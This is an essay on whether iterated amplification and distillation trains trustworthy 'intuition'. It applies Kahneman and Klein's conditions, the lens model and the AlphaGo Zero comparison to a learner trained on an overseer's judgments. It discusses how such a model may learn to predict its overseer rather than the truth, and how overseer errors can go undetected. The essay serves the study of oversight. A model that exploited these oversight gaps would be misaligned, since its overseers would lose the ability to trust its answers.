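# Is amplification and distillation a learning environment that produces trustworthy intuition?

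## What are the training loop and the conditions for trusting intuition?

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model to answer questions that are too hard for one person to answer or judge. In the amplification step, a person works through such a question with the help of several copies of the model. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the resulting answer on its own. The two steps alternate, so each improved model helps produce the answers that train the next one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, for training on tasks where nobody can supply correct answers or a score.

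The training loop produces a model that answers at once without showing its working. In a person, that would be intuition, and psychologists have long argued about when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman and Klein (2009) started on opposite sides of this argument, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they mostly agreed that the answer depends on the setting in which the professional learned. The same question applies to the trained model, and whether the loop was a good setting for learning is less obvious than it looks.

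### One round of the loop

Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. They chose it because the two usual ways of training a model both do badly on it. A model could learn to imitate human judgments of such designs, but those may be far from the best possible judgments. It could instead learn from how transit systems actually turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

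A person $H$ uses copies of the current model $X$ to answer a question $Q$, which of the two designs is better. $H$ splits $Q$ into smaller questions, first asking one copy which design would be more useful to travellers, and the copy gives a quick answer. $H$ then asks another copy to compare the total costs, and another to look for risks in each design. The copies might reply that the first design serves more commuters, that it costs a fifth more, and that its tunnel could run late. $H$ then decides which design is better by weighing the extra passengers against the money and the risk. This decision, $A$, is the answer of the whole group.

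$\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes $H$ together with the copies of $X$ that $H$ consults. This group is also called the amplified overseer because it produces the answers that the model trains on. Each of those answers is called an amplified target.

Distillation comes next. A full transcript of the session would run $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$, with every sub-question and sub-answer in it, but the model trains on the pair $(Q, A)$ alone. Training adjusts the model (the learner, in this role) until, given the question about the two designs, it predicts the verdict that the group reached. The separate steps about usefulness, cost and risk drop out. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to reach its answers by some route of its own, perhaps with heuristics that treat a problem as a whole, and they regard this as a strength, because solving a problem in independent pieces can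 be very inefficient. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, compresses the whole round into one line of pseudocode, which in the notation above reads

$$X \leftarrow \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)\big).$$

The post describes distillation as learning to guess directly what the slow process would have concluded. The question is whether that guess, the distilled intuition, is trustworthy.

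The copy of $X$ that compared the costs of the two designs answered quickly, using whatever intuition it had gained in earlier rounds. The sub-questions therefore have to appear in training as questions themselves. "Compare the total costs" gets its own session, in which $H$ asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. "Compare the construction costs" gets another, in which $H$ asks for comparable projects and how this one differs from them. Each session splits a question only once, but the splitting gets deeper over rounds because the copies that $H$ consults have already been trained on the results of earlier splitting.

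At first, $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can't use it, and $X$ learns only the easy answers that $H$ can give unaided. $H$ can then use $X$ to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns those answers in turn. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. For any single round, they assume only that $H$ and several copies working together do better than one copy alone, even if only ten per cent better and however inefficiently. Whether such small gains accumulate over many rounds is a separate question.

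In the original proposal, $H$ is mostly absent from the training loop. Because people's time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, $H'$, to predict which sub-questions $H$ would ask and how $H$ would combine the replies. They then use $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ to produce most of the training pairs. A training target may therefore come from a model imitating how a person would consult $X$. In their experiments, all on small algorithmic puzzles, a hand-coded procedure stood in for the human from the start.

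The other is that the proposal has no external reward, meaning that nothing outside the loop scores an answer. The standard for preferring one verdict on the transit designs over another is only implicit in how $H$ chooses to combine the sub-answers. That choice includes value judgments, such as how much risk of delay the city should accept. The hope is that $X$ learns these values along with the skill.

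This is unusual compared with how game-playing programs are trained. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. Their method, Expert Iteration, has the same outline as amplification. The network picks moves quickly, a slow search uses the network's hunches to find better moves, and the network then trains to imitate the search. But the search plays simulated games to the end, where the rules of Hex determine who won, so a bad hunch about a position is eventually exposed. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Expert Iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas amplification builds one from scratch. The transit designs have no equivalent of a finished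 Hex game to check hunches against.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose quick judgments were good, while much of Kahneman's work involved experiments in which quick judgments were bad. Their findings are compatible, since some professionals have good intuition and others don't. Klein and Kahneman wanted a way to tell them apart. They did not think asking the professionals would work, because a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

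Kahneman and Klein start from a definition of intuition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. An expert notices some feature of the situation, called a cue, which brings back something learned earlier, and that memory supplies the answer. In 1992, Simon called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a nurse who senses that a newborn is about to become gravely ill is doing the same sort of thing as a small child who recognizes a dog, and neither has to be able to say which cues they used. In one study they describe, nurses could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how.

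If intuition is recognition, we can trust it only when there is something to recognise and there has been a chance to learn it.

The first condition is that the environment is "high-validity", which Kahneman and Klein define as having stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. Validity is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on the observer. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker qualifies because a good player can learn which bets are favourable, even though favourable bets often lose.

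The second condition is that the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which Kahneman and Klein describe as prolonged practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal. They treat this condition and the first as necessary. They also come close to calling the two sufficient for talented people, since they expect people with enough ability to develop skill eventually if the environment offers valid cues and good feedback.

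Their favourite contrast is between a fireground commander, who directs a crew at a burning building, and a stock picker. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs of it. Commanders with more than ten years of experience of fires (some real, some imagined or talked through) usually think of a single course of action, imagine how it would play out, and go ahead if it seems to work. A stock picker may have just as many years in the job. But if public information could show how well a particular share will do, the price would already reflect it, so the stock picker can't learn to predict it from experience. Stock pickers get excellent feedback, since prices are public and move all day, but even good feedback about an unpredictable quantity teaches them nothing about what it will do next.

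Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of research on expertise, separate the two conditions in the same way, and add that predictability depends on the task, not the profession. A financial analyst can become expert at estimating what a company's stock is worth, because earnings and the going price-to-earnings ratio largely determine the answer, but cannot become expert at predicting the stock's future price from the same data. A model that answers questions of every kind may therefore have a valid learning environment for some tasks and not for others.

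Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" when feedback is clear and prompt, as in weather forecasting, where the forecaster knows within a day whether it rained. He calls the opposite kind of setting "wicked". The example that Kahneman and Klein find most compelling is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and the hunches kept coming true. He had plenty of practice and feedback that looked unequivocal, but he learned something false from it because his examinations were spreading the disease.

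### Carrying the conditions over to the loop

In the training loop, the trained model corresponds to the expert, and its quick answer corresponds to the intuition. The cues are the features of the question, and of any documents that come with it, that bear on the answer. The amplified target is the feedback, and the long run of question-and-target pairs is the practice.

No published work seems to apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions to amplification and distillation. The mapping is inferred from research on how people acquire skill and research on a way of generating training data, and it has the weaknesses of any such inference. The closest precedent is the work on Hex by Anthony and colleagues, who compare the imitation step to a person improving their intuition by studying example problems, and the search step to that person using the improved intuition to guide analysis. They use the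 analogy to explain how their method learns, but not to ask when the result deserves trust. They had less need to ask this because the rules of Hex determine who wins each game.

More recent papers invoke the conditions for other purposes. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein in introducing what it calls machine intuition, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of options without generating any text. The last stage of training uses the outcomes of actions in executable test environments, with labels from trial runs and exact calculation. This feedback is much closer to what the commander gets from watching the building than to anything in amplification, though the paper does not discuss the comparison. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses the conditions to decide which human experts are worth imitating when building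 automated judges of AI output. It suggests that some tasks in fields such as intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet the conditions. But a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein rely on, placed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly. Both claims can be true, since tasks within a profession differ, but the conditions are evidently hard to verify.

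The word "intuition" is also used without reference to the conditions for trusting it. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company Deep Cogito says that it trains its language models by iterated distillation and amplification and that the models develop more "intuition" as a result. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the system runs chains of reasoning during training and then trains the model on them. This is the developer's own claim about performance. A model could reach its answers with less explicit reasoning and still have learned in a poor environment.

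The mapping doesn't require a model to have a mind like a person's. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) describes language models as intuitive systems, but it likewise treats Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking as a heuristic that doesn't imply the models have a psychology. The two conditions are mostly about the environment and the training history, which one can examine without settling what goes on inside the learner. The mapping is imperfect in three places, though.

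Kahneman and Klein define validity by later events and outcomes, such as whether a building falls. In amplification and distillation, the feedback is an amplified target, which is another judgment, so whether the environment is high-validity becomes two questions: whether the features of a question reliably predict the target, and whether they reliably predict the right answer. Larrick and Feiler mention an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, from the stars to human behaviour, with no correspondence to what people then do. An apprentice whom this astrologer corrected promptly after every chart would have regular cues, fast and unambiguous feedback and ample practice, and would become very skilled at predicting the astrologer. How closely the training loop resembles this apprenticeship depends on how often the amplified targets are right, which can't be determined from the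 conditions alone.

The learner also influences its own feedback, unlike a fire commander, whose hunch does not affect whether the building collapses. In amplification, copies of the learner supply the sub-answers from which $H$ assembles the next target, so the learner can be trained on the copies' mistaken habits. This only partly resembles the case of the physician with the unwashed hands, because $H$ reviews the sub-answers and may notice the mistake.

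The remaining difference favours the model. Kahneman and Klein set their conditions for people, and they accept that statistical procedures can do better than people where cues are weak, because a procedure is more likely to find a weak cue and then applies it consistently. A trained model is the expert in the mapping, but it is also a statistical procedure, so a low-validity environment may reduce its accuracy less than a human professional's. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms still achieve only limited accuracy in such environments, and where no cue predicts the answer, no learner can do so reliably.

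### Kinds of error

Because the targets are judgments, some will be wrong, and the consequences for the learner depend on the manner in which they are wrong.

A random error varies from one attempt to the next, or from one similar question to the next, with no pattern the learner can predict. Human judges often make such errors, reaching different conclusions when given the same case information twice. An amplified overseer would be making random errors if it preferred the first transit design on Monday and the second on Tuesday, though nothing had changed.

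A learner can learn to reproduce a systematic error because it recurs on a recognisable kind of question. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas. He blamed part of the clinicians' poor performance on their consistent neglect of base rates, meaning that they discussed individual patients without mentioning how common the outcome was in general. Because this error is always in the same direction, anyone who watched enough case conferences could learn to predict it or to make it themselves.

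An error is detectable if some available check would expose it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that springs to mind is 10 cents. Adding the prices exposes the error, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Whether an error can be detected doesn't depend on whether it is random or systematic. The mistake in the bat-and-ball problem is systematic, since nearly everyone who errs says 10 cents, yet a line of arithmetic reveals it. People can still miss a detectable error, even when checking takes seconds. About half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer without checking it, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective universities.

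The verdict on the two transit designs is harder to check than that. Parts of it can be checked against evidence from outside the loop. For example, someone could compare an estimate of tunnelling costs with the final bill for a similar tunnel elsewhere. But there is no comparable record for checking the step at which $H$ weighs passengers against money and risk.

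## Do the questions contain reliable cues to the right answers?

A question's features can predict the overseer's answer well but the truth poorly, as they did for the astrologer's apprentice. Suppose that $H$ always estimates the cost of a tunnel by multiplying its length by a standard price per kilometre. Length then predicts the amplified target almost perfectly, but how well it predicts the final bill depends on the ground, which $H$ ignores. The estimates might be good in a city built on uniform clay, but in a city built on rock, gravel and old sewers, the learner would predict $H$ just as well and get the final bill wrong.

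Training works directly only on the prediction of $H$'s answer, which is also the easier one to check. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) makes this point with a model that predicts what Alice will say. Anyone can test the model by waiting for Alice to speak. The model might represent her thoughts in detail to make these predictions and still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" In amplification, the overseer takes Alice's place. A learner might have good information about soil and tunnelling costs but use it only to predict what $H$ will say.

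Medical judgments can carry no information about the outcome. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with how many months the patients survived. If the pathologists rated similar slides in similar ways, a model could learn to reproduce their ratings without learning to predict survival. In another study on the list, thirteen physicians graded the severity of heart failure, and their grades had a correlation of 0.62 with those of a single other physician. This correlation measures agreement with a colleague, and it would be just as high if the colleague were wrong about the patients.

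### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is a standard tool for keeping the two relations apart. It places the cues between the truth and a person's judgment, like a lens. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond brought the model into research on clinical judgment (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). The Brunswik Society (2025) describes a 1955 study by Hammond in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

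Researchers call this correlation between judgment and truth "achievement", and write it $r_a$. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that breaks it into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

A researcher first finds two weighted sums of the cues, one that best predicts the truth and one that best predicts the person's judgments. $R_e$ is the correlation between the first sum and the truth, so it measures how well the cues predict the truth. $R_s$ is the correlation between the second sum and the judgments, so it measures how consistently the person applies a rule. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums, and is high if the person's weights are close to those that best predict the truth. $C$ is the correlation between the two sums' prediction errors. It can differ from zero if, for instance, the person uses a cue that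 the researcher left out.

The equation also fits the training loop, with the target as the only cue. Imagine that over many tunnels the learner's cost estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with the targets, and the targets have a correlation of 0.60 with the final bills. Then $R_s$ is 0.95, $R_e$ is 0.60 and, because there is one cue and both correlations are positive, $G$ is 1. The learner's correlation with the final bills is

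$$0.95 \times 0.60 + C\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.60^2)} \approx 0.57 + 0.25\,C.$$

If the learner's departures from the targets have nothing to do with the truth, $C$ is 0 and the learner's correlation with the bills is 0.57. But $C$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the correlation can lie anywhere from about 0.32 to about 0.82. In general, for a learner's answer $L$, a target $T$ and the truth $Y$, the bounds are

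$$r_{LT}\,r_{TY} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{LT}^2)(1-r_{TY}^2)}.$$

That is a wide range for a learner that imitates its targets so closely. The learner could reach the top, well above the targets' own accuracy of 0.60, only by departing from the targets just where they are wrong, and in the right direction. Near the bottom, it would have kept the overseer's mistakes and smoothed away the exceptions that the overseer got right. Closer imitation narrows the range around 0.60. At a correlation of 0.99 with the targets, the range is about 0.48 to 0.71, and a perfect imitator gets exactly 0.60.

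A developer who has only the targets can measure the 0.95. Measuring the 0.60 and the value of $C$ requires an outside check, the final bills. Even with the bills, a developer who looked only at correlations would miss any error that shifts or scales all the answers alike. For example, if an overseer's estimates were all exactly a third too low, they would still correlate perfectly with the bills.

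Regular targets from the overseer are probably weak evidence that the world is predictable. They would be stronger evidence if people became erratic whenever a task had no good cues, but Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that people don't. Across 259 task environments, described in 78 papers and covering almost 320,000 judgments, the judges' consistency, $R_s$, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the predictability of the task, $R_e$. People followed their rules about as steadily on unpredictable tasks as on predictable ones. These were individuals rather than groups of model copies, and an amplified overseer might behave differently, but there is no obvious reason for $H$ to become less regular on a topic merely because nobody can predict it.

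### When the targets change

Kahneman and Klein require a stable relation between cues and outcomes, but amplification changes its targets by design. As the copies of $X$ improve, the same question about two transit designs gets a different verdict in a later round. Christiano and colleagues describe the learner as chasing a moving target. The model $H'$, which imitates the human, also needs continual retraining, because it has to predict how $H$ would respond to kinds of sub-answers that $X$ did not give before.

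The movement makes the overseer harder to predict, but not necessarily the truth. For example, the final bill for a tunnel does not depend on which round of training the model has reached. If the later targets are closer to the actual bill, the learner replaces a partly false regularity with a better one. Christiano and colleagues slow the movement by taking the sub-answers from a running average of the model's recent versions rather than from the latest version, and early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

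Targets can stop changing without being right. In the original experiments, every puzzle had a fixed answer on which the targets could settle. Estimates of a tunnel's cost could instead settle on a convention. If the copies of $X$ have learned that tunnels cost a certain amount per kilometre, and $H$ relies on their answers, the next targets will repeat that figure and the copies will learn it again. The relation between question and target would then be very stable, whatever tunnels actually cost.

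### Questions that training did not cover

While considering the transit designs, $H$ might ask a copy of $X$ how often a tunnel under the river would flood. If nothing in training resembled this question, the copy has to extrapolate, and $H$ uses its answer to build the target, so the sub-questions have to appear in training too. Christiano and colleagues could arrange that for their puzzles by choosing the mix of questions in advance, but for realistic tasks they leave it to the system's designer.

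The designer's job is difficult because the sub-questions depend on what $H$ decides to ask, which depends on the copies' latest replies, and those replies change from round to round. In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano 2018), a discussion thread offering $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach would fail, one commenter objected that nobody can sample the questions of later rounds because nobody yet knows what they will be. Christiano agreed that the questions shift as amplification proceeds, and wrote that one needs "a guarantee on a distribution that you can't sample from". He thought this was hard, but significantly easier than the whole problem of making an AI system safe.

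*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from the same year, extends this point. Each round produces a model that takes on more tasks and has more options than the last one, and evidence that the new model does well on the old tasks is not evidence about the new ones. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem for an experienced fire crew in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage. The signs of collapse may be there, but the crew has had no chance to learn them. Strictly, the crew lacks the opportunity to learn, while the environment may be as valid as before.

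Christiano hopes that $H$ can keep splitting an unfamiliar question until every piece is familiar. This would often work for tunnels, since a question about flooding comes down to rainfall, water levels and pumps. But splitting also removes context. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of a system that is driving somebody to an important meeting and has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon on the way. The answer depends on whether the bird is the last male passenger pigeon or a common pigeon in a city that has too many of them. A copy that receives only the question "May the car run over a pigeon?" has no cue to tell the two cases apart, however good it is. Smaller pieces are more likely to resemble something in training, but also more likely to leave out the deciding fact. $H$ would presumably have to learn how small to make the pieces for each subject.

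### Cues that only the overseer has

Luca Rade, a critic of the scheme, argues that it suffers from "information loss". A person who judges a transit design brings memories from long before the training began. Perhaps $H$ once lived in a city where a river tunnel flooded, and marks down every design that has one. The learner sees the question and the verdict but not the memory, so it will attribute the verdict to something it can see, such as the name of the engineering firm or the length of the risk section. Rade expects the distortion to grow over successive rounds, which is part of his wider argument about hidden errors.

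Rade reports that Christiano regards this as a general problem of learning rather than one specific to amplification. Rade disagrees. He points out that one person can learn over time how another makes decisions without ever seeing the other's memories. He thinks the fault lies with training methods that don't let the learner draw the information out of the person directly and adapt as it goes.

The example of the neonatal nurses in Kahneman and Klein's article supports Rade's view of what questioning can do. The nurses could not say how they recognised an infection, but researchers identified the cues by taking them through particular cases. Some of these cues were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model given only the patients' charts and the nurses' judgments might have missed the cues, especially if nobody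 had written them down.

Christiano is right, however, that the problem is general. It also affects lens model researchers, who try to reconstruct a person's judgment from the cues they can record. In some of the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, researchers gave each judge a list of cues with their values, and the leftover correlation $C$ averaged 0.03. In others, the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and $C$ averaged 0.13. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges were using information missing from the researchers' models.

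If $H$'s memory of the flood affects verdicts in a way that doesn't correlate with anything in the question, the learner can only average over it, and its answers will be less accurate but not wrong in any particular direction. The damage is worse when, as Rade describes, a visible feature happens to correlate with the hidden cue. If the same firm designed most of the river tunnels in the training questions, the learner may come to distrust the firm. Its answers would then match the targets for river tunnels, but not for a tunnel the firm designed through a hill.

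The argument is weaker for the loop as Christiano and colleagues built it. $H$ can turn a memory into a sub-question ("How often do river tunnels flood?"), and the system then trains on that question like any other. Only the memories that $H$ uses silently when combining the replies stay hidden. Also, the imitator $H'$ produces most of the targets, and $H'$ has only the transcript of a session to learn from. The learner gets the whole of any document that accompanies a question, whereas $H$ and $H'$ look at small parts of it. The learner could therefore, in principle, work out nearly everything that goes into a target. The flood in $H$'s old city is lost one step earlier, when $H'$ learns to imitate $H$. This makes the targets easier to predict, but they also lose any benefit of $H$'s experience.

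People cannot break some skills into sub-questions at all. In *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter doubts whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, because people have no access to the search habits that produce it and so cannot split up the work. Christiano held that copying human expertise raises different problems from the ones he was trying to solve, and that some of them may have no clean answer. This is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but it leaves the problem unsolved for someone who wants to know whether to trust the model's answer about a river tunnel.

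### What carries over from people to networks

The learner is a statistical procedure, and such procedures have an advantage over people where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with the results of a formula or other mechanical procedure. The procedure was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. Kahneman and Klein do not take this to show that clinicians are bad at learning, because most of the tasks were noisy or highly complex.

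Kahneman and Klein give the example of bank loans. Few borrowers default, and it is hard to predict which ones will, so a loan officer's experience doesn't help much. Formulas have largely replaced the officers, and the decisions have become faster, cheaper and fairer.

The lens model equation shows how much a procedure can improve on a judge. Suppose a task has weak cues, with $R_e$ at 0.30 and $C$ at zero. A judge with the average values that Karelaia and Hogarth found, 0.81 for $G$ and 0.80 for $R_s$, would reach a correlation of about 0.19 with the truth. A procedure with perfect weights and perfect consistency would reach 0.30, which is much better but still a poor guide to any single case. If $R_e$ is zero, both correlations are zero. The ceiling of $R_e$ applies to weighted sums of the listed cues. A neural network can combine cues in more complicated ways, so its ceiling may be higher.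 Low validity limits what a network can achieve, but it doesn't prevent the network from learning.

But a formula for loans is fitted to records of which loans defaulted. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for building such a procedure, and a network in the training loop has the overseer's judgment instead. The network therefore learns to use weak cues to predict the overseer. If $H$ is slightly more generous to designs with fewer sub-questions about risk, for example, the network might use this to predict verdicts more accurately, which wouldn't help anyone choose a transit system. Kahneman and Klein's finding about procedures applies fully to predicting the targets from the questions, but it applies to predicting the truth only as far as the targets follow the truth, unless the network has learned about the subject from another source.

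Consistency also doesn't protect a procedure from misleading feedback. A statistician who fitted a formula to the records of the physician with the unwashed hands would have correctly found that the physician's hunches predicted typhoid on that ward.

### Arithmetic, code and political forecasts

The two relations are closest in arithmetic. The question "What is 17 × 24?" fully determines its answer, and no later event can change it. $H$ can split it into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, get 340 and 68 from two copies of $X$, and add them to make 408. If $H$ and the copies make no mistakes, the target is the correct answer. Training a network to multiply large numbers at a glance may still be hard, but the difficulty would come from the learning, not from the cues.

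Code is similar as long as the question is about what a program does. The program's text, its input and the rules of the language determine the output, so a question such as "Does this function sort the list?" has a definite answer that $H$ can reach by following the program line by line. But whether the code is what the customer needs may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down, or on how many people will use the program next year. The overseer could still have firm habits about what good code looks like, such as short functions and plenty of comments, and the learner could predict those habits very well.

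Long-range political forecasting offers few, if any, reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' long-term predictions of political and economic events for about fifteen years. The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. For example, they argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

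Such a forecast can still be split up easily. If $H$ is asked whether a government will still be in power in twenty years, $H$ might ask about the economy, the army, the likely successors and the neighbouring countries, and combine the replies in the same sensible way each time. The learner could easily reach its correlation of 0.95 with these targets. But the sub-questions are also about the distant future, and splitting the question adds no new cue. The learner would acquire a quick and consistent sense of how a thoughtful person talks about whether governments will last.

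Business forecasts vary widely between these ends. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues list, thirteen executives, managers and sales staff predicted how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual number. In another, thirty-eight professional security analysts predicted the returns on securities, and the correlation was 0.12.

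The transit question has parts of both kinds. Ground conditions and the records of other projects give cues to construction costs. Predicting how many people will ride the trains in thirty years is closer to political forecasting. In the last step, $H$ weighs the passengers' convenience against the money and the risk. This step may have no right answer apart from what the people of the city would want after thinking it over. Learning to predict a judgment is the right aim here, provided that it is the judgment those people would reach.

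## Is the feedback fast and accurate?

Someone who picks a transit design waits about ten years to find out whether it was a good choice. A model in the training loop gets feedback as soon as the overseer finishes a question, and it can get feedback on millions of questions. The feedback is also clear, because each target is a definite answer. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", and few professionals get as much of it as this model does. But this feedback is about the overseer's answer, and it still takes about ten years to find out how the transit system turns out.

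Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts as being in a similar position. They may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman thinks this encourages overconfidence, because success at one task makes people trust themselves at another. A developer who watched the learner match one target after another could make the same mistake and conclude that it was good at judging transit systems, when it was only good at predicting $H$.

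A definite target can also hide doubt. If $H$ only slightly prefers the first transit design, the learner sees the same verdict as if the choice had been obvious. Anthony and colleagues measured this effect in the game Hex. They trained one network on the single move that the search chose, and another on the share of the search's 10,000 simulations that went through each possible move, which shows when two moves were nearly equally good. The networks failed to predict the search's chosen move about equally often, 47.0 and 47.7 per cent of the time respectively. Yet the network trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57 per cent of games against the other.

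### When the rules decide who won

Games are a useful comparison because they give accurate feedback within minutes. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Christiano drew a parallel between AlphaGo Zero and his own scheme in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).

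AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and quickly outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then runs the network about 1,600 times to explore promising moves, and usually produces much better move probabilities. This is the amplification step, with the search in place of $H$. Training the network to match the search's probabilities is the distillation step.

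The network also has another target. The program plays on until the game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner, and the network trains to predict that winner from each position along the way. Training minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's estimate of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's move probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's. The last term only discourages large weights in the network. Amplification has a counterpart to the middle term, since the learner is penalised for departing from the overseer. It has no counterpart to the first term, because nobody can supply $z$ for a transit design.

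Losing $z$ would matter a great deal in Go. The Hex search plays simulated games to the end, but AlphaGo Zero's search mostly stops before the end and relies on $v$ to judge the positions it reaches. Without $z$, the search would build on the network's untested evaluations, much as $H$ builds on the copies' replies. The rules would still correct the search where it reached the end of a game.

The rules also determine which networks may produce training data. Silver and colleagues made each new network play 400 games against the current best, and let it take over only if it won more than 55 per cent, a margin meant to rule out luck. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that making the distillation step safe would be the hardest part of Christiano's scheme. In Go, these matches at least show whether a distilled network plays well. But AlexMennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero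 metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single axis. People in a city care about more than one thing in a transit design, and two models that judge such designs cannot play a match to show which is better.

Silver and colleagues also tried learning mainly from a teacher's moves, by training a network of the same design on records of games by human experts. This network received fast and accurate feedback about what experts play, and it became better than the self-taught network at predicting human moves. But within a day of training, the self-taught program was beating it.

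Even in this favourable environment, the network's intuition remained much weaker than the search. After a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but the network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. It was still a very good player, rated close to an earlier program that beat the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors, which was rated 3,144.

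### Five puzzles without the answers

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from an overseer's answers with nothing like $z$ to correct it. They used five puzzles whose answers a computer can work out. OpenAI says these puzzles have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". The researchers kept the answers from the model and used them to measure how well it had done.

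| Puzzle | Question | How $H$ splits it | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the repeats, then continue from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
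| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to for all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

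The first puzzle is like a game in which 64 people pass parcels, and each person always passes to the same other person. If Ann starts with a parcel, who has it after 63 passes? $H$ asks one copy of $X$ who has it after 31 passes. If the copy answers Bob, $H$ asks another copy who has a parcel 31 passes after Bob does. That covers 62 passes, and $H$ finds the last one by looking up whom that person passes to.

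A hand-coded program served as $H$, so splitting a question required no judgment. The model $H'$ learned to imitate this program from the queries in the table, and then produced the targets for the learner. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to $H$. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on the true answers with ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification reduced the expert's work because $H'$ could produce the many pairs the learner still needed without the expert.

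Amplification solved all five puzzles, with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with training on the true answers. It also took about twice as much computation per question. Producing each target meant calling $X$ and $H'$ between three and ten times, and the learner then trained on it about ten times, so producing the targets took roughly as much computation as learning from them.

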